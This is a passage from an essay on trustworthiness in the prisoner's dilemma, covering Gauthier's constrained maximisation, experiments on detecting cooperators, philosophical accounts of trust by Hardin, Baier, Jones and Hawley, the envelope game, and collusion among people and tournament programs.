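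A constrained maximiser's success depends on how well people can read each other. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can guess their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Suppose that a share *r* of people are constrained maximisers and people meet at random. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, the straightforward maximiser fools her with probability *q*, so she cooperates and he defects. In all other cases both players defect.

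Everyone can therefore count on P, or 1 point, unless someone fools them. A constrained maximiser gains another R − P, or 2 points, when she meets someone like herself and they recognise each other. She loses P − S, or 1 point, when a cheat fools her. On average she gets

P + *rp*(R − P) − (1 − *r*)*q*(P − S).

A straightforward maximiser gains T − P, or 4 points, whenever he fools a constrained one, so he averages

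P + *rq*(T − P).

The constrained maximiser does better if *rp*(R − P) is greater than *rq*(T − P) + (1 − *r*)*q*(P − S). Dividing both sides by *rq*(R − P) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (T − P)/(R − P) + ((1 − *r*)/*r*) × (P − S)/(R − P).

With the usual payoffs, the right-hand side is 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

| Share of constrained maximisers | *p*/*q* must exceed | *q* must be below this, even if they always recognise each other |
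|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5 | 15% |
| 25% | 3.5 | 29% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 40% |
| 75% | 2.17 | 46% |
| 90% | 2.06 | 49% |

When constrained maximisers make up half the population, they do better than cheats only if they recognise each other more than two and a half times as often as cheats fool them. For example, if they recognise each other 80% of the time and cheats fool them 30% of the time, they average 1.65 points and the cheats average 1.6. If cheats fool them 40% of the time instead, they average 1.6 and the cheats average 1.8.

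The first part of the condition compares what a cheat gains by fooling someone (4 points) with what an honest person gains when others recognise her (2 points). The rest reflects the losses from trusting cheats, which grow as honest people become rarer. The second farmer in Hume's story avoids these losses because she moves after her neighbour has helped. For her, the condition is only that *p*/*q* exceed 2, however many cheats there are. Being disposed to return help therefore benefits her if neighbours help honest people more than twice as often as they help cheats. This makes it easier to justify being trustworthy by self-interest than to justify being both trustworthy and trusting.

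In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) improved the argument by allowing for accidental exploitation, where one constrained maximiser cooperates and the other defects after mistaking her for a cheat. With the usual payoffs, these accidents raise the average for constrained maximisers as a group, because the two players get 5 and 0 instead of 1 each. But Franssen argued that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single rational person who joins a population who simply follow rules.

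A lone newcomer can treat the share of honest people as fixed, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, that share depends on their choices. Suppose that *p* is three times *q*. Constrained maximisation is then the better choice when more than a third of people practise it, and straightforward maximisation is better when fewer do. Either disposition can sustain itself, so the formula doesn't determine which one a whole society of rational people should adopt.

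### Looking trustworthy without being so

A person who merely looked like a constrained maximiser would do better than a real one. If half the population is honest, and honest people and cheats are both taken for honest 80% of the time, cheats average 2.6 points and honest people average 1.4. Perfect imitation lowers *p*/*q* to 1, which is never high enough for honest people to do better than cheats.

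In *Morals by Convention*, Chiotis (2012) raises this problem and another that remains even if nobody can fake a disposition. Once two constrained maximisers have recognised each other, each could gain 2 points by defecting, so defecting at the last moment seems rational.

Gauthier answers the problem of imitation by arguing that people cannot completely hide their dispositions. In 1987, the economist Robert Frank suggested that this is because emotions like guilt produce signs that people can't easily control, such as blushing when they lie, so the surest way to look honest is to be honest. Frank still expected some cheats to persist, because checking for the signs takes effort. When cheats are rare, people check less, and cheats do better again.

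Gauthier thought that if it is advantageous to be disposed to keep agreements, it is also rational to keep them when one could gain by defecting at the last moment. The philosopher Derek Parfit denied that this follows. In an example from his *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man facing an armed robber takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad, because threats don't work on a madman. He then acts irrationally, even though it was rational to take the drug. A society can decide whom to trust without settling this dispute, because a neighbour who cannot bring himself to cheat is safe to deal with whether or not his honesty is rational.

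People who cooperate with everybody pose a further difficulty. The philosopher Peter Danielson replaced dispositions with computer programs that could examine each other before moving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two that did well. One, modelled on Gauthier's constrained maximiser, cooperates with any program that would cooperate in return. The other cooperates only if its partner would otherwise defect. Both cooperate with copies of themselves and defect on programs that always defect, but the second also exploits unconditional cooperators, earning 5 points from them instead of 3. So even where people can tell how others would act, self-interest supports cooperating only with those who would retaliate. The proposal requires more, because someone who cheats only unconditional cooperators is still failing to cooperate with cooperators.

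### The replica argument

*Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post, argues that two perfectly rational players in the same position must reach the same decision. Each therefore knows that the game can end only in mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and each prefers mutual cooperation. The clearest case is a player who faces an exact replica of herself.

The argument holds even if a player isn't certain that her partner will make the same move as she does. If the probability of a matching move is *s*, she averages 3*s* points by cooperating and *s* + 5(1 − *s*) by defecting. Cooperation is better when *s* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

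The usual objection to the replica argument is that a player's choice does not cause her partner's. Whatever he does, she gets more by defecting. The economist Ken Binmore, who wrote a long rebuttal of the argument, granted that two rational players will make the same move. But it doesn't follow that if one of them did something else, the other would do it too. To find the rational move, a player has to compare her options while holding her partner's move fixed, and that comparison favors defection. If the two moves could not differ, only one person would be choosing, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

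Philosophers still disagree about this, but even if the argument were sound, it would be little use among strangers. A commenter on the blog post pointed out that a cheat can claim to reason as his partner does, wait for her to cooperate and then defect. The argument also doesn't help the neighbour of the farmer who is about to emigrate. The neighbour has already brought in her corn, so her choice is no longer evidence of what he will do, and the argument gives her no reason to help him.

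### Choosing as if others could see the choice

The computer scientist Paul Christiano proposed a rule that does cover her case. Hoffman (2017) reports in *Taking integrity literally* that Christiano compares the consequences of his options, but pretends that choosing one lets everybody know he is "the kind of person who picks that option". If he is tempted to break a promise, he counts what he would have lost if the other person had known in advance that he would break it.

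The farmer would then help, because she would compare the 3 points she gets by helping with the 1 point she would have had if her neighbour had foreseen that she wouldn't help and stayed at home. She would ignore the 5 points, because she could get them only from someone who had misjudged her.

The rule has her act as if her choice tomorrow could change what her neighbour believed yesterday, which it cannot. Following it serves her interests only as far as people can foresee such choices. It earns more than breaking the rule if neighbours always recognise an honest person and also see through more than half of the cheats. Someone who is harder to read than that but still follows the rule does so for reasons other than self-interest.

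Hoffman endorsed something similar but thought it explained only the part of integrity that consists in keeping one's word. A person who gives weight to what everyone would think of her also gives weight to what bad people would think. Hoffman imagined someone deciding whether to hide Anne Frank's family from the Nazis when doing so would disappoint her Nazi neighbours. He held that their disappointment should have almost no moral weight.

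Christiano answered that she would reveal only that she would resist *if* she disagreed deeply with the people around her. Hoffman replied that the Nazis were hostile to independent principles even in people who happened to agree with them. He wanted integrity to include commitments that don't depend on anyone's approval, such as loyalty to a friend whom everyone else has abandoned.

### Binding oneself in advance

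Some people who judge acts by their consequences also adopt side constraints, which are rules they will not break even when breaking them would do more good. An example from Parfit shows why this could help them. A motorist breaks down in a desert at night, and a stranger stops. The motorist promises the stranger a large reward once they reach his home. But the motorist always does what is best for himself and cannot hide it, so the stranger drives away, foreseeing that he won't be paid. The motorist would have been better off if he were someone who kept his word even at his own expense.

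The same reasoning applies to the club treasurer. Suppose one candidate would never take the members' money, and another leaves it alone only because he thinks the auditors would catch him. Both will behave alike in most years, but the second may steal in a year without an audit, or if he misjudges the risk of being caught. Members who can see this difference have good reason to choose the first candidate.

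The second farmer benefits from binding herself to cooperate if doing so more than doubles the chance that others will help her, because each time they do, she gives up the 2 extra points she could have gained by cheating. The constraint must also be hard to undo. If she adopted it only because it benefits her, others may suspect that she will drop it when a clever argument convinces her that it no longer does. Her safest course is to cooperate without reconsidering whether it benefits her.

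### How many people cooperate once

Many people cooperate with strangers they will not meet again. In the single games that Gächter and colleagues ran, between 47% and 64% of players cooperated. On *Golden Balls*, where thousands of pounds could be at stake, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler found in *Split or Steal?* (2012) that 53% of finalists chose to split.

Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined more than three decades of experiments and found that talking beforehand raised cooperation by roughly 40 percentage points. If people only wanted points and nobody could enforce a promise, talking should have had no effect.

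If about half of people are willing to cooperate, Gauthier's condition requires these cooperators to recognise each other at least two and a half times as often as cheats fool them. Not all of these cooperators are constrained maximisers, though, since some may cooperate with anyone and others may have misunderstood the game.

### Can people spot cooperators?

Frank, Gilovich and Regan tested this in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). They had 99 people talk in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. Each player then chose privately whether to cooperate with each of the other two, and predicted what each of them would do.

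Players cooperated in 74% of these decisions and defected in 26%. Their predictions of cooperation were right 81% of the time and their predictions of defection 57% of the time, which is clearly better than chance. Overall, they were right about 76% of the time, but always predicting cooperation would have been right 74% of the time.

With the usual payoffs, the players' predictions were not accurate enough to make honesty advantageous. They expected cooperation in about 89% of the cases where their partner cooperated and about 60% of those where their partner defected, a ratio of roughly 1.5. Even the second farmer needs a ratio of 2. If T were 3.5 instead of 5, she would need only 1.25, so predictions this accurate can make honesty advantageous when the temptation to cheat is small.

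*Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2012) used a Dutch television show in which two finalists separately decided whether to share a prize. A little under half of the players shared. People in a laboratory watched recordings and estimated the chance that each player would share, before and after seeing the finalists talk. Their estimates were only 7 percentage points higher for players who shared than for players who didn't. The viewers rightly expected more sharing from women and from players who volunteered a promise.

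Later studies have had conflicting results on whether a conversation is enough to predict another player's choice. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (2013), Manson, Gervais and Kline let students chat in threes before telling them about the game. The students predicted each other's choices no better than chance. In *We Can See Inside* (2016), Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay ran three new studies in which players knew about the game before they talked, as in Frank's experiment. When they combined these with the earlier replications, predictions were again better than chance.

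A likely explanation is that people detect what someone is planning to do, and a person who hasn't heard about the game has no plan to detect. In 2007, Verplaetse, Vanneste and Braeckman found something similar with photographs. Observers could tell defectors from cooperators better than chance in photographs taken as the players made their decision, but not in photographs where the players had posed with neutral expressions.

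This would be enough for Gauthier, whose constrained maximiser needs only to foresee her partner's next move. It is less useful to a village choosing a treasurer, because the villagers have to predict what he will do years later. People also tend to assume that others share their own character, as players seem to have done in Orbell and Dawes's optional game. A record of someone's past actions takes longer to collect than a first impression, but it is harder to fake and depends less on who is judging.

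### Beliefs about a partner's honesty

A player's opinion of her partner affects her move, even if the opinion is wrong. *Belief Diversity and Cooperation* (Lukyanov and Li, 2025) models a single prisoner's dilemma in which some people are honest and always cooperate. Everyone else is strategic, but suffers a moral cost, such as guilt, after cheating an honest partner, though not after cheating another strategic player. A strategic player's goodwill therefore depends on whom she is facing, so it cannot be represented by a fixed weight on her partner's points.

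Suppose the guilt is worth 6 points. Against an honest partner, she gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − 6 = −1 by defecting, so she gains 4 by cooperating. Against a strategic partner who defects, she loses 1 by cooperating. If she expects all strategic players to defect, she should cooperate when she thinks her partner is more than 20% likely to be honest. If she expects them to cooperate, she loses 2 by cooperating with one, so the chance that her partner is honest must be above one third.

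Lukyanov and Li then ask whether it matters if players know how much their partners trust them. In the case they work out in full, not knowing this makes players with little trust in others cooperate less and players with a lot of trust cooperate more.

With the usual payoffs, this happens because a player who doesn't know her partner's opinion has to assume it is near the average. An unusually distrustful player therefore expects more cooperation than she would if she knew her partner shared her doubts, which makes her more tempted to exploit him, while an unusually trusting player expects less cooperation and is less tempted. For players who would lose more than 2 points by cooperating with a defector, a cooperative partner can have the opposite effect, because he removes the risk that kept them from cooperating.

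The model is purely theoretical, but it suggests that a stranger's defection may reflect the people she is used to dealing with as much as her conscience. Someone from a town full of cheats may defect against an honest partner and feel bad about it afterwards.

### What a single move reveals

When people expect to meet again, a self-interested farmer with a *w* of 0.9 helps her tit-for-tat neighbour just as a devoted friend would. Suppose half the farmers in a village would return help in any circumstances, and the other half only while it benefits them. After ten harvests of cooperation, the chance that a particular farmer belongs to the first half is still 50%, because both kinds have behaved identically. If she then returns her neighbour's help the day before she emigrates, when she no longer benefits from doing so, that chance rises to nearly 100%.

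The second mover's choice gives the clearest evidence. The emigrating farmer's neighbour has already helped her, so she cannot be acting from fear of exploitation or from a hope that he reasons as she does. If she helps him in return, she gives up 2 points either for his sake or to keep a rule she will not break.

If she defects by staying at home on her last day, her neighbour learns less about how she would have behaved if she were not leaving. She may have kept every agreement for thirty years because she needed her neighbours, and she might have kept the next one for the same reason. Her defection does not show that her record was false, but the record gave no evidence about how she would act on her last day.

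Evidence from single encounters is also hard to collect. If the farmer thinks her neighbour might write to someone in her new village, she has a reputation to protect again, and her help is weaker evidence that she is trustworthy. Acts reveal the most when people expect nobody to hear about them, so others usually learn of them by accident.

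## Trustworthiness and the fear of retaliation

A farmer might return every favour for thirty years only because she needs her neighbours. She would meet the proposal's standard, since she cooperates with everyone who cooperates with her. Many philosophers would still deny that she is trustworthy. They think that if someone behaves well only because others would otherwise punish her, nobody should trust her when there is no threat of punishment.

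A shopkeeper, for example, might give his regular customers full weight because they would go elsewhere if he cheated them, but give a tourist short weight and keep the difference. With a *w* of 0.9, honest dealing with a regular is worth 30 points to him, and cheating would put 27 of those points at risk to gain an extra 2. The tourist will never come back, so honesty earns him 3 points and cheating earns him 5.

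Suppose a man cheats a tourist who paid him. The proposed definition counts this against him, because the tourist cooperated by paying and he defected. But if he moves to a village that tourists never visit, everyone he deals with can retaliate, so he cheats nobody and builds up a perfect record, although his character hasn't changed.

Immanuel Kant used a similar case in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, even a child, because honesty is good for business. Kant thought the shopkeeper's action was what duty required but had no moral worth, because he did it for profit.

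### Encapsulated interest

The political scientist Russell Hardin held a view close to the proposal and called it trust as "encapsulated interest". InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes his definition from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002): I trust you because I think that "you value the continuation of our relationship" and therefore have your own reasons to take my interests into account.

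On this account, people are trustworthy towards particular others in particular matters. The shopkeeper is trustworthy towards his regulars about weights and prices as long as he wants their custom, but not towards the tourist. Hardin required more than interests that happen to coincide. If the shopkeeper gave full weight only because the miller delivered flour in sealed bags, his customers could rely on the weight, but he would not be taking their interests into account.

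In *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, Farrell discusses the philosopher Lawrence Becker's objection that trust of this kind amounts to no more than knowledge and power. A regular customer knows what the shopkeeper wants and can withhold it, so it is unclear what she adds by saying that she trusts him. Farrell thinks Becker oversimplifies considerably. A robber with a knife also has knowledge and power, but the shopkeeper wants the robber to leave and the regular to come back.

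### Goodwill and being counted on

The philosopher Annette Baier drew a sharper line between trusting people and relying on them in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Shoppers who no longer trust each other, she wrote, may still rely on each other's fear of the security guards to keep anyone from poisoning the food on the shelves. For Baier, trusting someone means relying on his goodwill, and if he fails, he betrays the person who trusted him as well as disappointing her. The regulars likewise rely on the shopkeeper's fear of losing their business. Unless he also wishes them well, they do not trust him in Baier's sense.

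Baier also proposed a test for whether a trusting relationship is morally sound. It fails if either person relies on something in the other that would weaken once the other learned of this reliance. If the shopkeeper learns that his regulars rely on his wanting their business, he will want it just as much as before. But he may also rely on their not knowing that he cheats people who are about to leave town. If they found out, they would check the scales before they moved away.

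Someone can be honest with a stranger without feeling any particular goodwill, so another philosopher, Karen Jones, described the right motive more narrowly. In *Trustworthiness* (2012), she held that A is trustworthy towards B in some matter if A is competent in it and would treat the fact that B is counting on A as a compelling reason to do what B is counting on. The shopkeeper does not meet this definition, because it makes no difference to the shopkeeper that the tourist is counting on the flour being weighed honestly.

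His treatment of the tourist doesn't settle whether he is trustworthy towards his regulars, though. Jones could call him trustworthy towards them if he is honest because he feels bound only to people he knows, but not if he is honest only for their money. The difference would show when a regular stopped being useful to him, for instance on her last visit before she emigrated.

### Keeping commitments

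In *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019), Katherine Hawley took trustworthiness to be a matter of not leaving commitments unfulfilled, regardless of the motive for fulfilling them. A shopkeeper who posts a price per kilogram commits himself to giving a full kilogram to anyone who pays. If he gives full weight to his regulars but short weight to a tourist, the regulars have no complaint, whatever his reasons for treating them fairly. But he is not a trustworthy shopkeeper, because he made the same commitment to the tourist.

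He could fix this without becoming any kinder. If he put up a sign saying that he bargains over every sale and that customers should bring their own scales, he would no longer be committed to giving the tourist a full kilogram at the posted price. Hawley thought that trustworthy people are also careful about which commitments they accept, since someone who sincerely promises everything to everybody will let many people down.

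Commitments also help explain what people owe each other, which the payoff table does not show. If a farmer agreed to help with his neighbour's harvest and then stayed at home, he let his neighbour down. If he never agreed to help and nobody in the village expects it, he may be ungenerous, but Hawley would not call him untrustworthy.

### Trust and assurance

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi separated trust from what he called assurance. People have assurance when they expect someone's incentives to make him behave well, and trust when they expect his character to. Yamagishi imagined a man with a machine in his throat that would make him swallow a thousand needles if he lied. Anyone who knew about the machine could believe what he said, even if he was thoroughly dishonest. A shopkeeper's regular customers have assurance because they can stop coming if he cheats them, but a tourist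 who won't be back anyway has to rely on trust.

Yamagishi thought that assurance could keep people from learning to trust. In a survey published in 1994, he and Midori Yamagishi found that Americans trusted other people in general more than Japanese respondents did, despite Japan's reputation for close and stable relationships. They attributed the difference to those relationships, arguing that people who deal mainly with partners who cannot easily cheat them have little need to judge strangers. Consistent with this, American students in an earlier experiment cooperated more than Japanese students when nobody could punish free riders, but the two groups cooperated about equally under a strong system of penalties.

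The two countries differ in many ways besides how stable their relationships are, so comparing them can't establish the cause. Survey answers about "most people" also depend on whom respondents have in mind. But if Yamagishi was right, a society that relied entirely on people watching each other could have an excellent record of cooperation and still be bad at dealing with outsiders.

However, incentives do not always replace trust. In *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) varied both trust and enforcement in an experiment and found that trust can matter more when enforcement is strong. They attribute this to multiple equilibria. When honest trade and mutual suspicion can both be self-sustaining, people's beliefs about each other help determine which one results.

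### The case for relying on incentives

Defenders of Hardin's view can reply that nobody can see motives. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, outsiders predicted defection more accurately than the students who had chatted with their partners, but probably not accurately enough to make honesty advantageous in single encounters. A customer who has to know whether a shopkeeper is honest at heart before she buys flour may never buy any.

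People may not know their own motives either. Hardin (2004) points out that in a small, close society, moral commitment and the fear of sanctions give people reason to act the same way, so either would be enough. Someone who has always had both reasons to be honest may not know what he would do if one disappeared.

A society can also change incentives far more easily than it can change people's motives. Suppose tourists start to post reviews. The shopkeeper gains 2 points by cheating a tourist and loses 3 whenever a bad review turns away a customer he would have served honestly. If bad reviews turn away more than two such customers for every three tourists he cheats, he does better to be honest. An inspector who checks his scales could have the same effect. In both cases, he would sell tourists a full kilogram even though he would still like to cheat them.

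This reply works well for flour, but it assumes that people pay attention to incentives. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* reports experiments in which participants often decided whether to trust a partner without finding out how much the partner could gain by betraying them. They understood that a larger temptation made betrayal more likely, but underestimated how much. A tourist who thought about the shopkeeper's position would check the weight before she left.

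Motives are not completely hidden either, because people can infer them from what someone does in different circumstances. A regular who sees the shopkeeper cheat a tourist learns something about the shopkeeper's motives that no number of her own purchases could have shown her. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós et al., 2025) simulates a player who works out what others probably want and believe, and cooperates with those who seem to be like itself. Cooperation emerged in populations where such players could evolve.

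### Cooperating without looking

The regular has a selfish reason to care about the shopkeeper's motive, because it affects what he will do when cheating her becomes unusually profitable. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) show this in *Cooperate without looking* with a model called the envelope game. (This is Moshe Hoffman, not the Hoffman who wrote about bad intent.) In each round, an envelope contains a note of how tempting it is for the first player to defect. The temptation is usually low but occasionally high. She can open the envelope before choosing her move, or choose without looking. The second player sees whether she looked and what she did, and then either continues the relationship or ends it.

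The shopkeeper could face the same situation. Suppose a dealer offers him spoiled flour every week. If he sells his customer good flour, they each get 3 points. If he sells her spoiled flour, he gets 5 points in an ordinary week and 50 in a shortage, which happens one week in ten, while she falls ill and loses 40. He can ask the dealer's price before deciding or send the dealer away without asking, and his customer can see which he does. If she leaves, neither gets anything more from the other. Otherwise, she returns the next week with probability 0.9.

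The table gives the total points each can expect, with his first.

| His plan | She leaves if he asks the price or cheats | She leaves only if he cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask, always sell good flour | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| Ask, but always sell good flour | 3, 3 | 30, 30 |
| Ask, and cheat only in a shortage | 7.7, −1.3 | 40.5, −6.8 |
| Always cheat | 9.5, −40 | 9.5, −40 |

If she leaves only when he cheats, his best plan is to ask the price every week and wait for a shortage. He then gets 50 points at once, more than the 30 he can expect from staying honest. She does worse than if she had never bought from him, even though he usually serves her honestly for several weeks first.

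If she also leaves when he asks the price, he can no longer wait for the best moment to cheat. Once he has asked, she will leave whatever he does next, so he may as well cheat. Before asking, he doesn't know whether there is a shortage, so he can expect only 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5 points from cheating. That is less than 30, so he does best by never asking and always selling good flour. She has no reason to change her rule either, so their strategies are in equilibrium.

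Let *a* be what the first player gets each round by cooperating. Cooperation without looking can be an equilibrium if *a*/(1 − *w*) is at least the *average* temptation, but cooperation with looking requires it to be at least the *highest* temptation. In the flour example, the shopkeeper can be honest without looking if *w* is at least about 0.68, but while looking only if *w* is at least 0.94. If *w* is between those values, his customer can rely on him only if he doesn't look.

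When *w* is above 0.94, he would lose more if she left than he could gain by cheating her, even in a shortage, so she need not care whether he asks. She also has little reason to care if the harm is small. If she lost less than 27 points from spoiled flour, she would gain on average even from a shopkeeper who cheated in every shortage. Hoffman and colleagues therefore expect people to tolerate calculating partners when betrayal is either not very tempting or not very harmful.

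She has reason to leave a man who asked the price, even if he sold her good flour. If there is even a small chance that he will ask, she does better by paying attention to whether he does, because a man who asks is waiting for a reason to cheat. Hoffman and colleagues show that the equilibrium can pass the stricter test of subgame perfection. They also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread from random starting mixtures. Some populations settled on cooperation without looking, and others ended in constant defection, which is always an equilibrium too.

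In another version of the model, the first player checks how likely the relationship is to continue. This fits the shopkeeper's treatment of the tourist, since he finds out whether a customer lives nearby before he weighs the flour. A regular who notices this can expect him to cheat her too once he hears that she is moving away. A shopkeeper who never asks gives up some chances to cheat, but his customers have more reason to rely on him.

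The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that someone who makes amends out of calculation deserves distrust, because the same calculation may lead him to cheat when nobody is likely to catch him. An apology that takes more from a cheat than he gained may deter him this time, but it doesn't show what he will do when the gain is larger.

The model depends on people being unable to look secretly. Hoffman and colleagues think this is often realistic, because people who weigh their options hesitate or ask questions. But a shopkeeper could still learn the price of spoiled flour in private. Someone who refuses to look may also keep a promise when breaking it would be better for everyone. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people want politicians to weigh the consequences for the public but not for themselves.

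### Experiments on uncalculating help

*Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea in two experiments, which measured whether people checked what helping would cost them and how quickly they decided. People calculated less when others could see how they decided. Those who helped without calculating seemed more trustworthy to observers, and in fact were.

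Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, later tried to replicate one central result from each of 26 papers and succeeded with 14. The result from Jordan and colleagues did not replicate, although the new sample had 1,826 participants instead of 735. Holzmeister and colleagues caution that such a failure does not necessarily extend to a paper's other findings.

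Engeler and Raihani (2024) had more success in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*. In their experiment on helping, 1,311 people each had 10 pence and could help the victim of an unfair trust game. They knew only that helping would cost between 0 and 10 pence, and they could check the exact cost before deciding. Each then played a trust game with an observer. When the observer could not see whether they had checked, 78% checked the cost, compared with 69% when the observer could.

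Helpers who had not checked returned 49% of the money that observers entrusted to them, while those who had checked returned 44%. Observers sent 63% of their money to helpers who had not checked and 61% to those who had, but this difference was not statistically significant. Observers who understood the instructions very well sent 68% and 63% respectively, a difference that was just significant.

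Checking the cost is therefore a real but weak sign of untrustworthiness, at least when only pennies are at stake. The envelope game concerns rare, large temptations, which an experiment with 10 pence cannot reproduce.

Engeler and Raihani also let people pay to punish the cheat instead of helping the victim. People again checked the cost less often when observers could see them. But observers did not clearly trust punishers more for not checking, and those punishers did not return significantly more money. A person who punishes without hesitation may care about fairness or enjoy hurting people, so observers can infer less about whether that person is trustworthy.

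The evidence is weaker for a related claim, that people cooperate more when they must decide quickly. Hoffman and colleagues cite it in support of their theory, but a *Registered Replication Report* on the original experiment found no sign that time pressure itself caused cooperation. Among people who obeyed the time limits, those who had to hurry did contribute more, but that comparison excludes everyone who was too slow, which probably explains the difference.

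### People who need not fear retaliation

Suppose the shopkeeper becomes mayor and controls the courts, the market licences and the inspectors. His old customers can no longer punish him by going elsewhere. He can treat all of them as he treated the tourist, however often he expects to meet them, because a high *w* restrains only someone whose partners can retaliate.

His attitude to other people then matters far more than it did in the shop. Writers on malevolent people in power define malevolence as a tendency to disvalue other people's wellbeing or to fail to value it. This definition is broader than malice because it includes indifference. An indifferent mayor can do great harm when he gains from it, but he has no reason to hurt people when he doesn't.

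A malicious mayor does have a reason to hurt people. Suppose he can give up 1 point to make someone else lose 10. An indifferent mayor would keep his point, but one who places a weight of −0.2 on other people's points values their loss at 2 points, so he comes out 1 point ahead by hurting them. As a shopkeeper with the same weight and a *w* of 0.9, he would have cooperated with a tit-for-tat neighbour for as long as they both stayed in the village, so nobody could have detected his malice from his good record.

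Laboratory studies that find few spiteful students give only limited reassurance about rulers. People who care little about others may want power more than most, and may be better at getting and keeping it. If so, they will be more common among rulers than among students. They also have good reason to hide what they are like. Some deceive themselves as well, and a person can sincerely believe in a noble cause while treating people cruelly. A candidate's stated principles and good works therefore can't rule out malevolence.

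Voters who waited for proof of malice would therefore often wait until the mayor was too powerful to remove. They can instead keep the power to retaliate against any mayor through fixed terms, outside audits and courts that the mayor does not appoint. Because these limits apply to every mayor, voters can adopt them without accusing anyone, and a well-meaning mayor loses little by them. Voters also don't have to see malevolence as all or nothing, or hate people who have more of it than most.

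No set of limits covers everything, so voters also have reason to consider a candidate's motives. The best evidence is how he has treated people who could neither help nor harm him, such as the tourist in the shopkeeper's case.

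## People and situations the prisoner's dilemma leaves out

The case for judging people by whether they cooperate assumes that many encounters are structured like a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, the two players can hurt each other equally, each gains by defecting, and their choices affect nobody else. Many real encounters don't meet at least one of these conditions, and in some of them this standard seems to praise or blame the wrong people.

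### Cooperation at other people's expense

In the original story, the cooperators are bank robbers. Each helps the other by keeping silent, but the bank's customers would prefer that both confess. The prosecutor creates the dilemma to make the robbers betray each other. Competition authorities do much the same when they offer leniency to the first cartel member to confess.

Suppose the two millers in a village agree to charge high prices. If both keep to the agreement, each gets 3 points, and if they compete, each gets 1. If one secretly undercuts the other, he gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The agreement earns the millers 4 more points in total than competition would, but it leaves the villagers 6 points worse off. A miller who never undercuts a loyal partner is a conditional cooperator towards that partner, but the villagers would be better off if he did undercut him.

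Many people readily cooperate in this way. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, had pairs of students in Germany roll dice in private. The first student reported his roll to the second, who then rolled and reported hers. If the reports matched, each earned that number of euros; if not, neither earned anything. Honest pairs would have matched in about 17% of rounds, but the pairs claimed a match in 81.5%. Students who played both parts alone claimed a match in 55%, so people lied more with a partner. When the second student got one euro regardless of the reports, pairs still claimed a match in about 42% of rounds, even though her lies benefited only her partner.

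Half of the second students claimed a match in all 20 rounds. All five whose partners had reported only sixes did so, compared with five of the other fifteen. Those five seem to have taken their partners' sixes as encouragement to claim matches.

This experiment measured how willing people are to cooperate when somebody else pays. It was not a prisoner's dilemma, because neither student could gain by letting the other down. The students may not have minded much that the experimenters were paying. According to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, Wouda and colleagues later found the same pattern but a smaller effect. In *Collaborative Dishonesty*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) combined experiments with 10,923 participants and found that groups lied less when their lies harmed third parties. They found no overall effect of sharing the profits equally,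 which Weisel and Shalvi had thought especially corrupting.

Some people still lie when it harms a third party. In Gross, Leib and colleagues' *Ethical Free Riding* (2018), whatever people gained by lying came out of a donation to charity. Some participants could ask for a new partner after every three rounds. Liars tended to leave honest partners, but those paired with other liars asked to leave only 3.5% of the time. About 71% of the people who could choose were mostly dishonest. Nearly two thirds of the honest minority preferred a lying partner, which let them share the profits without lying themselves.

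Letting people choose their partners protects honest people from cheats, but it also helps cheats find each other. When people had to change partners every three rounds, only 9% of lies earned the maximum, compared with 31% when they could choose. With forced changes, though, fewer pairs were completely honest, so the total gained by lying was about the same.

Caring about other people may not prevent this kind of cooperation either. *Bribery and the Role of Public Service Motivation and Social Value Orientation* found that people in Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands who gave more weight to another person's payoff were more willing to take part in bribery, which can benefit the person they are dealing with at the expense of a public they never meet.

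In 2004, computer scientists used loyalty among their own programs to win a new version of Axelrod's tournament. The University of Southampton's *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* credited the victory to collusion between programs. According to *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007), each program began with a fixed sequence of moves that served as a code. When an ordinary member recognised the team's leader, it cooperated in every round while the leader defected, so the leader got 5 points a round and the member got nothing. Ordinary members always defected on outsiders. The rules set no limit on entries, so the researchers entered four teams of 28 programs, and the winner scored 13% more than the best rival.

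After its opening moves, the winning program played tit for tat with outsiders, so anyone who watched only those matches would have taken it for an ordinary conditional cooperator.

The ordinary members could sacrifice points to their leader and still outscore every outsider. In simulations where chance altered 10% of moves, a leader and four members played against 18 other programs. The leader averaged 2.57 points a round, the members about 2.29, and the best outsider 2.22. Always Cooperate came last with 1.82. Mistakes could not set off retaliation between members, and they gained more from this than they lost to the leader.

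In *Mr. Nice Guy and the Cosa Nostra*, Slany and Kienreich report that they also entered a team, along with a single program based on tit for tat. That program came first or second among individual strategies in its leagues, so reciprocity still worked well for programs without accomplices.

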